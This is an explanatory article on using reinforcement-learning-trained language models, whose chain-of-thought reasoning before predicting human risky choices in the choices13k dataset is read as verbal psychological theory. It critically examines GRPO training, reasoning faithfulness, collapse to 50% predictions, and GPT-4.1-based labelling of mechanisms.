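# Reading a language model's chain of thought as a source of verbal theories of human behaviour

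## Why researchers want a theory in words from a model that predicts choices

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When trained on the results of psychology experiments, it can predict what people choose in such experiments, often more accurately than the theories psychologists developed for that purpose. Because these predictions come without reasons, some cognitive scientists have tried since 2025 to train language models to reason in words before predicting, and they read this reasoning as a theory of why people choose as they do.

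Many of psychologists' existing theories of choice are cognitive models, which describe the mental process behind a behaviour precisely enough to predict it. These models usually consist of equations or a computer program. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) describes one for gambling decisions called BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools). In BEAST, people compare the average payoffs of two gambles and add in the results of several mental simulations. One simulation assumes the worst outcome, and another treats every outcome as equally likely. Researchers can use the model to predict which gamble people will prefer, and the simulations are also a claim about how people think.

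A verbal theory is an explanation of behaviour in ordinary language, without equations or code, such as "people dislike risk". Anyone can read a verbal theory and argue with it, and it can describe a process that nobody has yet formalised. But it doesn't specify amounts, so two psychologists can both accept that people dislike risk and still disagree about whether 30% or 60% of people will turn down a particular bet. A formal theory has to give a number. For example, in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) define a theory of risky choice as a function that takes the payoffs and probabilities of two gambles and returns the probability that a person picks the first.

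### A choice between $27 and a gamble

*Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt so far to get a verbal theory out of a predictive model. It illustrates the approach with a choice between option A, which pays $27 for sure, and option B, which pays $25 with a probability of 90% and $92 with a probability of 10%. Psychologists call this a risky choice because at least one option has an uncertain outcome.

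An option's expected value is its average payoff over many plays, calculated by multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the results. For option B that is 0.9 × $25 + 0.1 × $92 = $22.50 + $9.20 = $31.70, which is $4.70 more than the sure $27. About 71% of the human choices were for B. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would choose B every time, so at least the other 29% of choices need explaining.

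Psychologists have names for several possible explanations. Risk aversion is a preference for the safer of two options even when the riskier one has the same or a higher expected value. Bourgin and colleagues give the standard example, in which most people choose $0 for certain over an even chance of winning or losing $100, although both options have an expected value of zero. Loss aversion, the tendency to care more about avoiding a loss than making an equal gain, explains that choice just as well. The certainty effect is a disproportionate preference for certain outcomes over probable ones. Probability weighting means that people treat a stated probability as larger or smaller than it is, typically giving small chances too much weight. A person who treated the 10% chance of $92 as if it were 15% would value option B at about $35.

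These ideas overlap. In the $27 problem, risk aversion and the certainty effect both favour A, while overweighting the small chance of $92 favours B. Neither option can lose money, so loss aversion seems to matter only if a person treats the $27 as already in hand and counts $25 as a $2 loss. With all these ideas available, a researcher could fit a verbal account afterwards to almost any split between A and B.

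Equations help, but even with them, a single problem cannot show which theory is right. In Peterson and colleagues' model, the probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with its value, scaled by a number for how consistently people pick the better option. If value means expected value, setting that number to 0.19 gives 71% for option B. If people instead value each payoff by its square root, setting the number to 3.4 also gives 71%. The square root is a simple way to express risk aversion, because each extra dollar counts for less than the last. The two theories give different predictions only on other problems. If people were offered $1 for sure or an even chance of $2 or nothing, those following the expected-value rule would split evenly, while 73% of those following the square-root rule would take the sure dollar.

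### The choices13k dataset

Separating theories in this way takes many problems, and choices13k, the dataset that Zhu and colleagues use, was built to provide them. Bourgin and colleagues introduced it in 2019 with 242,879 judgments on 13,006 pairs of gambles, collected from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant completed 20 problems and received $0.75 plus a bonus of 10% of the winnings from one problem drawn at random. In 16 of the 20 problems, participants got feedback on their choices, which could include what the option they passed up would have paid.

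Published counts of the problems differ. Peterson and colleagues analyse 9,831, Zhu and colleagues split 14,564 into training and test sets, and *SimBench* (2025), a collection of tests for language models that simulate people, lists 14,568. Counting repeated presentations of the same pair separately may explain some of the difference.

A model has to predict the choice proportion, the share of choices that went to each option. On average only about 16 people faced each problem, so an observed 71% has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points. Participants also chose repeatedly between the same two gambles. A figure of 71% could therefore mean that most people always took B while the rest always took A, or that nearly everyone switched between the two, which would need a different psychological explanation.

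The setting in which choices are collected also affects what a model learns. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, trained neural networks on choices13k and on a smaller laboratory dataset, then tested each network on the other's data. A network fitted to the laboratory choices had a mean squared error (the average squared gap between predicted and observed choice proportions) of 0.0053 on new laboratory problems and 0.0277 on choices13k. The online participants' choices in choices13k were closer to an even split, even where one gamble was plainly better. Thomas and colleagues could account for more than half of the discrepancy by assuming that some of these participants were guessing and the others were choosing more noisily. A theory drawn from choices13k is thus partly a theory of how people behave in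 an online task, and a list of psychological biases may be the wrong description of some of that behaviour.

Peterson and colleagues used the dataset to measure how much more accurate a model becomes as it is given more freedom. Their version of expected utility theory, in which a network learns how much each payoff is worth to people, picked the majority's option in 81.41% of problems. Letting people distort the probabilities too, as in prospect theory (the best-known account of such deviations, from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky), raised this to 82.33%. A network free to combine all the numbers in any way reached 84.81%, but the team judged that it offered "limited psychological insight". It is a function from gambles to probabilities, which satisfies their definition of a theory, but nobody can tell from it why people choose as they do. A further model, restricted to mixing a few classic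 forms of utility and probability weighting, was nearly as accurate, at 84.15%. So a readable theory can predict well, though in this case human theorists had to supply the forms.

### What Centaur predicts, and what it leaves out

Centaur predicts people's choices across much of experimental psychology, as the unconstrained network does for gambles. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built it from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a network's output. They trained it to predict participants' responses in Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments they had rewritten as plain text. Psych-101 contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people, on tasks that include gambling, memory and learning which of several slot machines pays best.

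On participants held out of its training data, Centaur beat the specialised cognitive models in all but one of the experiments where the team could compare them. Its average score corresponds to a probability of about 64% for the response a person actually made, against about 57% for the specialised models. Centaur also predicted choices in three tasks that differed from those in its training data: a familiar task with magic carpets instead of spaceships in the cover story, a slot-machine task with a third machine added, and a test of logical reasoning, a subject the team had deliberately left out of Psych-101. It also helped to predict how long people took to respond.

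None of this identifies a mental process. Centaur returns probabilities for the possible responses, and whatever it has learned about people is spread across billions of parameters. Binz and colleagues used Centaur to help build a readable model of one task, but they leave the study of its internal workings to future research and describe turning Centaur into a theory as the next step. The NOMIS Foundation's announcement of the work, *AI that thinks like us* (2025), goes further and presents Centaur as a bridge between interpretable theories and predictive power. Zhu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Centaur, accept that it predicts well but see limited explanatory power.

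Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) go further in *Not Even Wrong*. They argue that Centaur proposes no cognitive mechanisms at all and so leads towards a unified model of behaviour that leaves out cognition. Their best evidence is that serious theories of memory rule out patterns that a network like Centaur could learn if its training data contained them. No such theory allows memories to become easier to retrieve as time passes, or long lists of words to be easier to remember than short ones. Binz and colleagues did find that, in a set of economic games, Centaur predicted people's responses with 64% accuracy and an artificial agent's with only 35%. But this doesn't answer the objection, because the model had already been trained on human data, and the objection is about what the same method would have learned from different data.

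More generally, the fact that two systems produce the same outputs cannot show that they use the same process. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that if researchers compare only behaviour, a system that thinks and one that does not may appear equivalent. In BBC Science Focus' *This ‘digital brain’ could soon simulate ethically forbidden experiments*, an outside expert drew an analogy with a robot trained to perform cello pieces, saying that studying it would reveal nothing about how a human cellist plays, thinks or feels.

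### Getting the model to write its reasons

Centaur was trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which an already trained model learns to reproduce given answers, here the recorded human choices. For the $27 problem, the answer would be "29% for A, 71% for B". The records contain no reasons, so the model isn't trained to give any.

Language models can also write step-by-step text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A reasoning trace is one chain of thought, written for one problem. Developers often improve such reasoning through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses, a rule scores them, and the kinds that score higher become more likely. In the outcome-based version, the model writes its own reasoning without being told what it should contain, and the reward depends only on its final prediction and its format.

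Zhu and colleagues propose to apply this to human choices and to treat the resulting chain of thought as "a verbalized account of underlying cognitive mechanisms". They hope to learn something about people from reasoning that helps to predict them. They fine-tuned a small language model on choices13k with outcome-based reinforcement learning, and it predicted about as well as versions that had learned the answers directly. Nobody can study thousands of traces closely, so they used a second language model, the summariser, to label pieces of the text with mechanisms such as "risk aversion".

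The reasoning a model writes may have little to do with its prediction. Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought reflects what actually produced the model's answer. Explanations written after the answer are a poor guide to what produced it. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) explains that a language model asked why it gave an answer produces a justification, not a record of its internal activity. The model generates that justification with the earlier answer already in its input. A chain of thought comes before the prediction and is part of the input the model uses to generate it, so the reasoning can affect the prediction, though it may have little effect.

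### From a label to a claim about people

Suppose the trace for the $27 problem contains an expected value of $31.70 for option B, a comment that some people will prefer the guaranteed money, and a final prediction of 70% for B. The summariser labels it "expected value" and "risk aversion". Going from those labels to a statement about the people in the experiment takes three inferences, each of which can fail even if the other two hold.

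The summary must match the traces. A remark about guaranteed money fits the certainty effect at least as well as it fits risk aversion. If option A became a 99% chance of $27, the certainty effect would predict that people find it noticeably less appealing, while ordinary risk aversion would predict hardly any change. A summariser that picks the wrong label gives readers the wrong theory, even if the trace was faithful to the model and true of people.

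The traces must also drive the model's prediction. The proposal differs from simply asking a language model for its opinion because it treats accurate predictions as evidence for the explanations in the traces. But language models are trained on a great deal of psychology and can write a sensible paragraph about risk aversion for almost any gamble. The model might predict 70% because it recognises a familiar pattern in the numbers, and would have done so whatever the paragraph contained. The paragraph could still be correct about people, but the accuracy of the prediction would then be no evidence for it, and researchers could just as well have taken their explanation from a psychology textbook.

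Finally, the traces must describe how people actually decide. Suppose a model calculates $31.70, compares it with $27 and bases its prediction on the gap, and a summariser reports this correctly. A participant might have chosen B without multiplying anything, having noticed only that its worst result is $2 less than the sure thing and that $92 is appealing. The prediction is right and the trace is faithful, but the theory is false of that participant. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) makes the same distinction. It accepts that predicting a decision and producing a sensible rationale for it are both achievements, but argues that an explanation needs grounds for believing that the account tracks what shaped the person's decision. Choice proportions alone rarely provide those grounds, because the data record the same choice of B for a person who multiplied and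 a person who was drawn to the $92.

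## Training a model to reason before it predicts human choices

Zhu and colleagues used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct as their backbone model, meaning the model before their fine-tuning. It has about seven billion parameters, and the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained it to follow instructions. They trained three copies on choices13k, two with supervised fine-tuning to give the choice proportions directly and one with reinforcement learning to write its reasoning first. Because all three had the same backbone and data, differences between them should come from the training method.

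The team used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original parameters and trains only small matrices of new ones added alongside them. The new parameters numbered 80.74 million, about 1% of the total. The choice data don't describe any psychological ideas in words, so the ones in the finished model's traces must come from the backbone.

Zhu and colleagues put 13,102 problems in the training set and kept 1,462 for testing. They split the data by problem, so a pair of gambles that appears more than once in choices13k could not end up in both sets.

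The researchers tell the model in the prompt that it is "a knowledgeable and insightful psychological theorist", show it two options and ask what proportion of people will choose each. The reinforcement-learning copy must explain its reasoning step by step and then give two percentages in JSON. The supervised copies get nearly the same prompt but must give only the percentages.

This wording affects what kind of theory the model can produce. The model predicts what a crowd will do rather than making the choice itself, so it reasons as an observer. If a trace contains expected values, the model may be using them only to estimate how attractive each option is, so they don't necessarily imply that participants calculate anything. Casting the model as a psychological theorist also encourages it to use textbook vocabulary, whether or not that vocabulary helps with the prediction.

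### What the model gets rewarded for

For each training problem, the model writes 12 completions. Each completion is a reasoning trace that ends with a prediction, and can be up to 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments) long. Its reward is 1 minus the absolute difference between the predicted and observed share of people who chose option B. If the two predicted percentages don't add up to 100, or either is outside the range 0 to 100, this reward is zero.

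The training algorithm is a version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It gives each completion an advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of all completions for the same problem. Training makes completions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

In the $27 problem, people chose B 71% of the time. Suppose for simplicity that the model writes three completions instead of 12, and they predict 60%, 71% and 90%. Their average reward is 0.90.

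| Predicted share for B | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.89 | −0.01 |
| 71% | 1.00 | +0.10 |
| 90% | 0.81 | −0.09 |

Training then makes the second completion more likely and the third less likely, with little effect on the first. Supervised fine-tuning instead trains the model to reproduce the text "71", without directly measuring whether a wrong answer is off by one point or forty.

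The advantage applies to the whole completion. If the trace that led to 71% contained a correct calculation, a mistaken remark about loss aversion and a sentence of filler, all of that text becomes more likely. Over thousands of problems, remarks that regularly accompany good predictions should become more likely relative to those that don't, but a remark that doesn't affect the prediction can easily remain.

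The model can earn a format bonus of up to 0.5, with 0.25 for including exactly one JSON answer and 0.25 for placing that answer after the reasoning. It learned to do both within the first few training steps. Once all 12 completions in a group earn the full bonus, it raises each completion's reward and the group's average by the same amount, so it cancels out of every advantage and only the accuracy of the predictions distinguishes the completions.

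The reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is true, so a trace full of false statements about people earns the maximum if it ends in the right number. Accurate predictions are therefore evidence for the reasoning only if they depend on it, and rewarding outcomes doesn't ensure that they do. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a smaller model from the same Qwen family on 40 reasoning tasks and measured how much its answers changed when they cut its reasoning short. Training made the model more accurate, but on 19 of the 40 tasks it also made its answers depend less on its reasoning.

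### Accuracy and cost

The mean squared error on the test problems was .0144 for supervised fine-tuning, .0148 for reinforcement learning, and .0155 for the third copy, which the team trained in the style of Centaur, so that only the choice proportions in the text counted in training. None of the differences is statistically significant. The significance tests seem to treat the errors of two copies as independent samples. Because all three copies faced the same problems, a paired comparison might have detected a smaller difference. An error of .0148 corresponds to a typical miss of about 12 percentage points. Before any training, the backbone's error was .0694, or about 26 points.

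Much of the remaining error may be noise in the data. With so few people per problem, even exact predictions of the true proportions would often miss the observed ones by several percentage points. The three methods may have tied because all were close to the best accuracy possible on these problems.

Zhu and colleagues also cite two specialised networks from Peterson and colleagues. The Mixture of Theories model, which combines a few classic theories, had an error of .0113. Neurally augmented prospect theory, in which networks learn the shapes of the utility and weighting functions, had an error of .0204. The error of the model trained with reinforcement learning falls between the two, but the comparison is rough. Peterson and colleagues tested their models on about 1,000 problems from a filtered set of 9,831. Seror (2026) explains in *A Random Rule Model* that this set excludes gambles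 with hidden probabilities and gambles without feedback. Problems with feedback each have more recorded choices, so their choice proportions are more precise. Zhu and colleagues used the larger, noisier set, and the specialised networks would probably do worse on it too.

Seror's own model competes more directly with a verbal theory. It combines 12 fixed rules, such as comparing the worst outcomes of the two gambles, using weights that depend on the pair of gambles. On the filtered set its error was .0117, compared with .0114 for Mixture of Theories when Seror reran it. Anyone can read the rules, so a theory of these choices can be readable and nearly as accurate as the best specialised network without coming from a language model.

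Reinforcement learning also required far more computation. It took 80 hours on four H100 chips, or 320 chip-hours, while each supervised copy took about five hours on a single A100, an older and slower chip. Zhu and colleagues used about 2,500 more H100 hours on pilot runs and control experiments. The finished model also requires more computation to use, because it writes several hundred tokens before each prediction. Generating predictions for the full dataset at every saved stage of training took about 30 hours for reinforcement learning and five for either supervised method.

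The extra computing produced the traces but did not improve accuracy, so its value depends on whether the traces explain anything. The tie in accuracy also somewhat weakens the argument for the traces, since a model can evidently predict these choices just as well without a verbal account. Yu and colleagues similarly found that, on the tasks where reasoning had ended up with little influence, a model trained to answer directly did about as well as one trained to reason. But a tie alone cannot show that the reasoning-trained model's predictions don't depend on its traces, and Zhu and colleagues tested that separately by swapping traces between models.

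### How the traces changed

Even before training, the backbone could write a plausible trace for the $27 problem. The trace included the expected value of both options, a comparison of the two, and a discussion of how people feel about risk. Traces still had these elements after training, but according to Zhu and colleagues, they referred more to psychological factors and cognitive biases.

The traces grew longer during the first epoch, or pass through the training problems, and then settled at 500 to 650 tokens. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) attributes part of the growth in trace length seen in other models to a flaw in the original GRPO, which averages over the length of a completion, so that a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one. Zhu and colleagues used that paper's corrected algorithm, so this flaw is unlikely to explain their longer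 traces. The added length does not by itself show that the reasoning improved.

They also asked GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, to act as an expert in decision-making and rate the completions from 0 to 100. The ratings rose modestly at first, levelled off after about one epoch and dipped slightly towards the end. Test error was lowest much later, after 2.6 of the three epochs, so the predictions kept improving at least a little after the ratings had stopped rising. One would expect this from a reward that measures only the prediction, though another language model's rating is weak evidence of a theory's quality.

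### The collapse to 50%

Before using the algorithm that produced these results, the team tried the original GRPO. With it, the model settled on a single repetitive trace, calculating the expected values of both options and then predicting 50% for each, whatever the problem.

An even split is the most common result in choices13k, which may have helped make it the default. Thomas and colleagues attribute the pull towards even splits to guessing and noisy choices. Seror's model fits this explanation, since it gives about 54% of its weight to two rules that always pick the same side, regardless of what the gambles offer.

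Always answering 50% also predicts choices surprisingly well. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (Hong, Fan and Wang, 2026) reports that this strategy has a mean squared error of .0488 on 8,931 problems from the dataset, which implies an average reward of at least about 0.78 out of 1 on those problems. The untrained backbone's error is much higher, at .0694, though it was measured on a different selection of problems. A model could therefore improve considerably on the backbone without using any information about the gambles.

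Zhu and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by changing the reward, but this didn't work. They tested squared error and cross-entropy in place of absolute error, and they tried bonuses for varied predictions. They then prevented the collapse by removing a step from the original GRPO, which divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how much those rewards differ.

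In the example above, the standard deviation is 0.078, so the best completion's advantage of +0.10 becomes about +1.3. Suppose the three completions had instead predicted 70%, 71% and 72%. Their rewards would be 0.99, 1 and 0.99, and the best completion's advantage would be less than +0.01. But the standard deviation would be about 0.005, and dividing by it gives an advantage of about +1.4. A difference of one percentage point, which is much smaller than the noise in the data, would then push the model about as hard as the difference between 71% and 90%. Without the division, the push would be about 15 times weaker than in the first example.

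*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* recommends not dividing by the standard deviation, because doing so gives too much weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. When Zhu and colleagues dropped the division, training became much more stable, and absolute error was the most stable of the rewards they compared. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, have since proved that when answers are simply right or wrong, the standard deviation is exactly the size of the training update, so whether an algorithm divides by it determines which problems the model learns most from. Predictions of choice proportions earn partial credit, so the proof doesn't cover them directly, but there is some evidence that dropping the division helps beyond right-or-wrong tasks. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful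 Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports better results from the same change when training a model to express how uncertain it is.

The collapsed model also shows that a sensible trace can be misleading. Its traces contained a relevant calculation that a summariser could fairly have labelled "expected value", but the model predicted 50% regardless of the result.

### A smaller backbone

Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same training and test problems with Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a Google model with about two billion parameters.

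| Training method | Error with Qwen-2.5-7B | Error with Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | .0144 | .0162 |
| Centaur-style fine-tuning | .0155 | .0163 |
| Reinforcement learning | .0148 | .0526 |

Gemma trained with reinforcement learning predicted choices about as poorly as a model that always answers 50%, judging by the figure from Hong and colleagues. Its traces mentioned many biases, but it failed to calculate and compare expected values. Zhu and colleagues think this failure probably contributed to the poor predictions and conclude that the method depends heavily on the backbone model.

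That conclusion is plausible, but it rests on comparing two models that differ in more than their ability to calculate. They come from different companies and had different training, and settings that suited Qwen may not have suited Gemma.

The supervised results complicate the team's view that expected value is critical for explaining human behaviour. When Gemma could answer directly, it predicted people's choices nearly as well as Qwen, so writing out the expected values can't be necessary for predicting these choices. It may be necessary for a model that has to reason in text before it predicts, but that would be a fact about how language models work and wouldn't show whether the people in the experiment compared expected values.

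### Whether training can produce a new theory

Zhu and colleagues see the Gemma result as support for the elicitation hypothesis, the idea that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to produce what it could already produce, and teaches it little that is new. One reason to expect this is that the model learns only from completions it has written itself, so training cannot reward an idea the model never writes down.

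The best-known evidence comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. With a single attempt, models trained by reinforcement learning beat the base models they were trained from. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses could produce this result, so the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models could solve in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had written at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems.

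*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

Other results point to a larger role for training. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), the number of problems a trillion-parameter model could solve within 1,024 attempts rose early in training, then levelled off. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can combine simple skills into solutions that the starting model didn't produce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) finds that training can reinforce new reasoning when a teacher gives a little guidance on problems near the limit of the model's ability. As of October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still described the role of training as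 debated.

This debate is mostly about mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked. The many-attempts test makes little sense for human choices, because a model that keeps guessing numbers between 0 and 100 will eventually hit a correct answer of 71 without any theory. Reading the reasoning, as Yue and colleagues did, wouldn't settle the matter either. Mathematicians can tell whether a proof is valid, but researchers have no known correct explanation of why people chose option B to check the model's reasoning against.

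If the elicitation hypothesis is right, reinforcement learning selects among explanations that psychologists have already published rather than discovering new ones. That could still be useful, because psychology has many named biases, and a method that picked out the ones that help to predict choices across 13,000 problems would give researchers somewhere to start.

Zhu and colleagues concede much of this. They think a language model trained before Kahneman and Tversky developed prospect theory would probably not have discovered it through reinforcement learning alone. But they add that a model could still apply ideas from other fields, such as physics or computer science, to human behaviour if its backbone had already learned them. Such an explanation could well be new to psychology. However, they give no example of one from their own traces, and a prompt that asks for a psychological theorist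 makes such borrowing less likely.

Methods that work with numbers have less trouble here. When Peterson and colleagues fitted their neural version of prospect theory, they left the shape of the probability weighting open. The network learned from the choices alone to give low and medium probabilities too much weight, though the distortion was smaller than psychologists usually find. The researchers had to supply the idea that people might distort probabilities, but the fitting could then find the distortion by adjusting a curve in small steps, each of which improved the predictions a little. The language model's reward also gives partial credit for a prediction that is nearly right, but it gives none for coming close to an idea. The model would therefore have to write some version of the idea by chance before training could make it more common.

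## Condensing thousands of traces into a list of mechanisms

The trained model's traces are 500 to 650 tokens each, so those for the 1,462 test problems alone are about as long as five or six novels. Zhu and colleagues condensed the traces in two ways. They grouped similar passages with a clustering algorithm, and they had GPT-4.1 name the psychological mechanisms in each passage. Their conclusions about people come mainly from the mechanisms GPT-4.1 named.

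Both methods begin by splitting the traces into pieces. The model usually writes its reasoning as a list of steps or headed sections, so a simple program can split a trace wherever a new item begins. Zhu and colleagues call each piece a thought, and their example trace splits into five. Because the split follows the layout, a calculation of both expected values counts as one thought if it is under a single heading, but as two if each option has its own heading.

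### Grouping similar thoughts

To compare thoughts by meaning, the team used a small language model to turn each one into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers. Similar sentences get similar lists. The team then used t-SNE, an algorithm that tries to keep near neighbours close together, to turn these lists into points on a flat map. They divided the points on the map into nine groups, a number they chose, using k-means, which places one centre per group and assigns each point to the nearest centre. They named each group after the thought at its centre.

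They read the nine groups as five kinds of reasoning:

- calculating the expected values of both options
- roughly comparing those values
- considering psychological influences such as biases
- considering people's attitudes to risk and how much the outcomes vary
- making a final prediction that depends on how far apart the expected values are

This is a believable description of how the model lays out a typical trace, but the map is weaker evidence of how many kinds of reasoning there are. K-means returns nine groups whenever a researcher asks for nine, even if the points form a single uniform cloud. The map can also mislead, because *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that researchers cannot always infer from it how strongly the original data cluster. In one of the paper's examples, the map shows two clear clusters although all the data points are almost equally far apart.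 In another, the map is a shapeless blob although the data, apart from one deliberately placed point, divide easily in two. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026) points out that random points on a high-dimensional sphere are all roughly the same distance from each other, which leaves the algorithm little information about which ones belong together.

Embeddings of real sentences aren't random, and t-SNE preserves clusters that are compact and far apart, so some of the nine groups are probably real. Running k-means on the original 384-dimensional embeddings, with several numbers of groups, would show which thoughts stay together. Even then, the groups might mostly reflect wording. A thought that concludes "risk aversion will matter here" and one that concludes it won't would probably have similar embeddings.

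### Naming the mechanisms

For the second summary, Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 one thought at a time and asked it to list the "standard psychological effects or cognitive biases" in each. They told it to use only the most relevant established terms and add no explanation. They set its temperature, which controls randomness, to 0 so it would give nearly the same answer each time.

The paper's appendix lists 33 mechanism labels that appeared in at least 10 problems, with 17,226 counts between them.

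| Mechanism label | Count | Share of listed counts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 6,495 | 37.7% |
| Risk aversion | 5,210 | 30.2% |
| Loss aversion | 1,676 | 9.7% |
| Certainty effect | 1,453 | 8.4% |
| Risk seeking | 710 | 4.1% |
| Probability weighting | 470 | 2.7% |
| Framing effect | 278 | 1.6% |
| 26 other labels | 934 | 5.4% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that expected value and risk aversion matter most in explaining and predicting these choices. Much of the research on risky choice has catalogued people's departures from rationality. The team suggests that psychologists pay more attention to "rational characterizations of human behavior", including theories in which people make rational use of limited mental resources.

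This conclusion counts risk aversion as rational, which it may not be. Expected utility theory allows a rational person to avoid risk, but prospect theory, which describes departures from rationality, also predicts that people will often do so. The label "risk aversion" therefore can't favour one theory over the other. Expected value and risk aversion together make up 68% of the listed counts, and expected value alone makes up 38%.

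The conclusion also assumes that common labels are important. The model may calculate expected values in one thought, compare them in the next and mention the gap again at the end of the trace. GPT-4.1 could then label "expected value" three times in that trace, but label a bias that changed the prediction by 20 points only once.

### The examples in the prompt

Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for established terms and gave it three examples: "Expected Value", "Loss Aversion" and "Risk Aversion". These are also the three most common labels, accounting for 13,381 of the 17,226 listed counts, or about 78%.

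This overlap, visible in the paper's appendix, doesn't prove that the examples influenced the labelling. All three ideas are standard in gambling research, and the researchers may have picked them because they had already seen them in the traces. There is also some evidence against a strong effect. When the team applied the same analysis to the traces of the smaller Gemma model, "expected value" was rare or absent, so GPT-4.1 evidently didn't attach that label to everything it read.

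Having "Risk Aversion" in the prompt might still have a weaker effect by tipping GPT-4.1 towards that label and away from "certainty effect", especially in borderline cases such as the remark about guaranteed money. The ratio of 5,210 to 1,453 between the two labels is therefore less reliable than the high count for expected value.

Researchers could settle the question by labelling the same thoughts three times, once with the original prompt, once with no examples and once with different ones, such as "Certainty Effect", "Probability Weighting" and "Regret Aversion". If the counts barely changed, the examples would be harmless. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) uses a similar design to study how language models summarise people's life stories. It compares the themes a model finds in a story with and without extra context, so any systematic change must come from the context.

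Researchers could also check the loss aversion label without any new labelling. They could take all the problems that received the label even though neither option can lose money, and search their traces for the word "loss". If many of these traces never mention a loss, GPT-4.1 is probably adding the idea itself.

### What the labels leave out

Because GPT-4.1 had to use established terms, the list can't reveal a new mechanism. Zhu and colleagues hope a model might borrow ideas from physics. Suppose the model had done so and explained that people stay with an option until the gap in value passes a threshold, just as a block starts to slide only when pushed hard enough. GPT-4.1 would have had to translate this into the nearest textbook bias or leave it out.

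It didn't always follow the instruction. Besides the 33 main labels, the appendix lists well over 100 rarer ones, and some of them, such as "Multiple Gains Effect" and "Range Seeking", don't look like standard terms. If the traces contain anything new, one of those labels may refer to it, but someone would have to go back to the traces to find out what the idea was.

The rare labels also include many near-synonyms, which the team counted separately. The main list has separate entries for "assumption of equiprobability" (49), "equiprobability bias" (41) and "assumption of equal probability" (12). They total 102, more than ambiguity aversion (99), which the team mentions when discussing the results. "Complexity aversion" barely makes the main list with 11, and "simplicity preference", "simplicity bias", "simplicity effect" and "preference for simplicity" all fall below the cutoff. Merging such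 labels wouldn't change the top four, but it would change the order further down, where less familiar mechanisms are more likely to appear.

It's also unclear whether some labels describe a theory about people or a step in the model's own working. The equal-probability labels could refer to a claim that people treat all outcomes as equally likely, which is one of the simulations in BEAST. But some gambles in choices13k hide their probabilities, and the model may have assumed equal chances just to calculate an average.

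"Expected value" has the same problem on a larger scale. It is a property of a gamble, not a psychological effect or a bias, and GPT-4.1 can apply the label whenever the model multiplies payoffs by probabilities. Zhu and colleagues define a cognitive mechanism as a verbal theory of how people reach a decision, and arithmetic alone doesn't meet that definition.

More generally, a label records only that a thought mentions an idea. One trace for the $27 problem might read, "Most people dislike risk, but B's worst outcome is only $2 lower, so this will hardly matter." In another, the model might lower its prediction for B from 90% to 70% because people dislike risk. Both traces would be labelled "risk aversion" and count equally, even though the model relies on the idea only in the second.

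A better prompt could recover some of this information by having GPT-4.1 record, for each mechanism, whether it is accepted in the trace, which option it favours, and how much it changes the prediction. Researchers could then compare these records with the model's numerical predictions, which they cannot do with a list of names.

### Checking the labels against human coders

Zhu and colleagues don't report comparing GPT-4.1's labels with labels from human coders. The 20 people they recruited, mostly students and academics, judged whether a trace from before or after training was more reasonable, but didn't assess the labels.

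Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made this kind of check on human reasoning in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*. They asked participants to voice every thought while playing the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. A language model then turned each transcribed think-aloud report into a graph of the player's search, where every link is an operation such as adding 8 and 3.

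Two of the researchers coded 50 randomly chosen transcripts by hand, and the team measured how many changes it would take to turn one coder's graph into another's. All seven language models they tested agreed with the human coders less than the human coders agreed with each other (p < 0.002 in each case). But the gap was moderate, and the best three models' agreement scores overlapped a good deal with those between the two humans. The team judged the graphs good enough to use with some caution. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they chose, coded all 4,947 transcripts in less than two hours for $74. This would have taken 816 hours at the human coders' pace.

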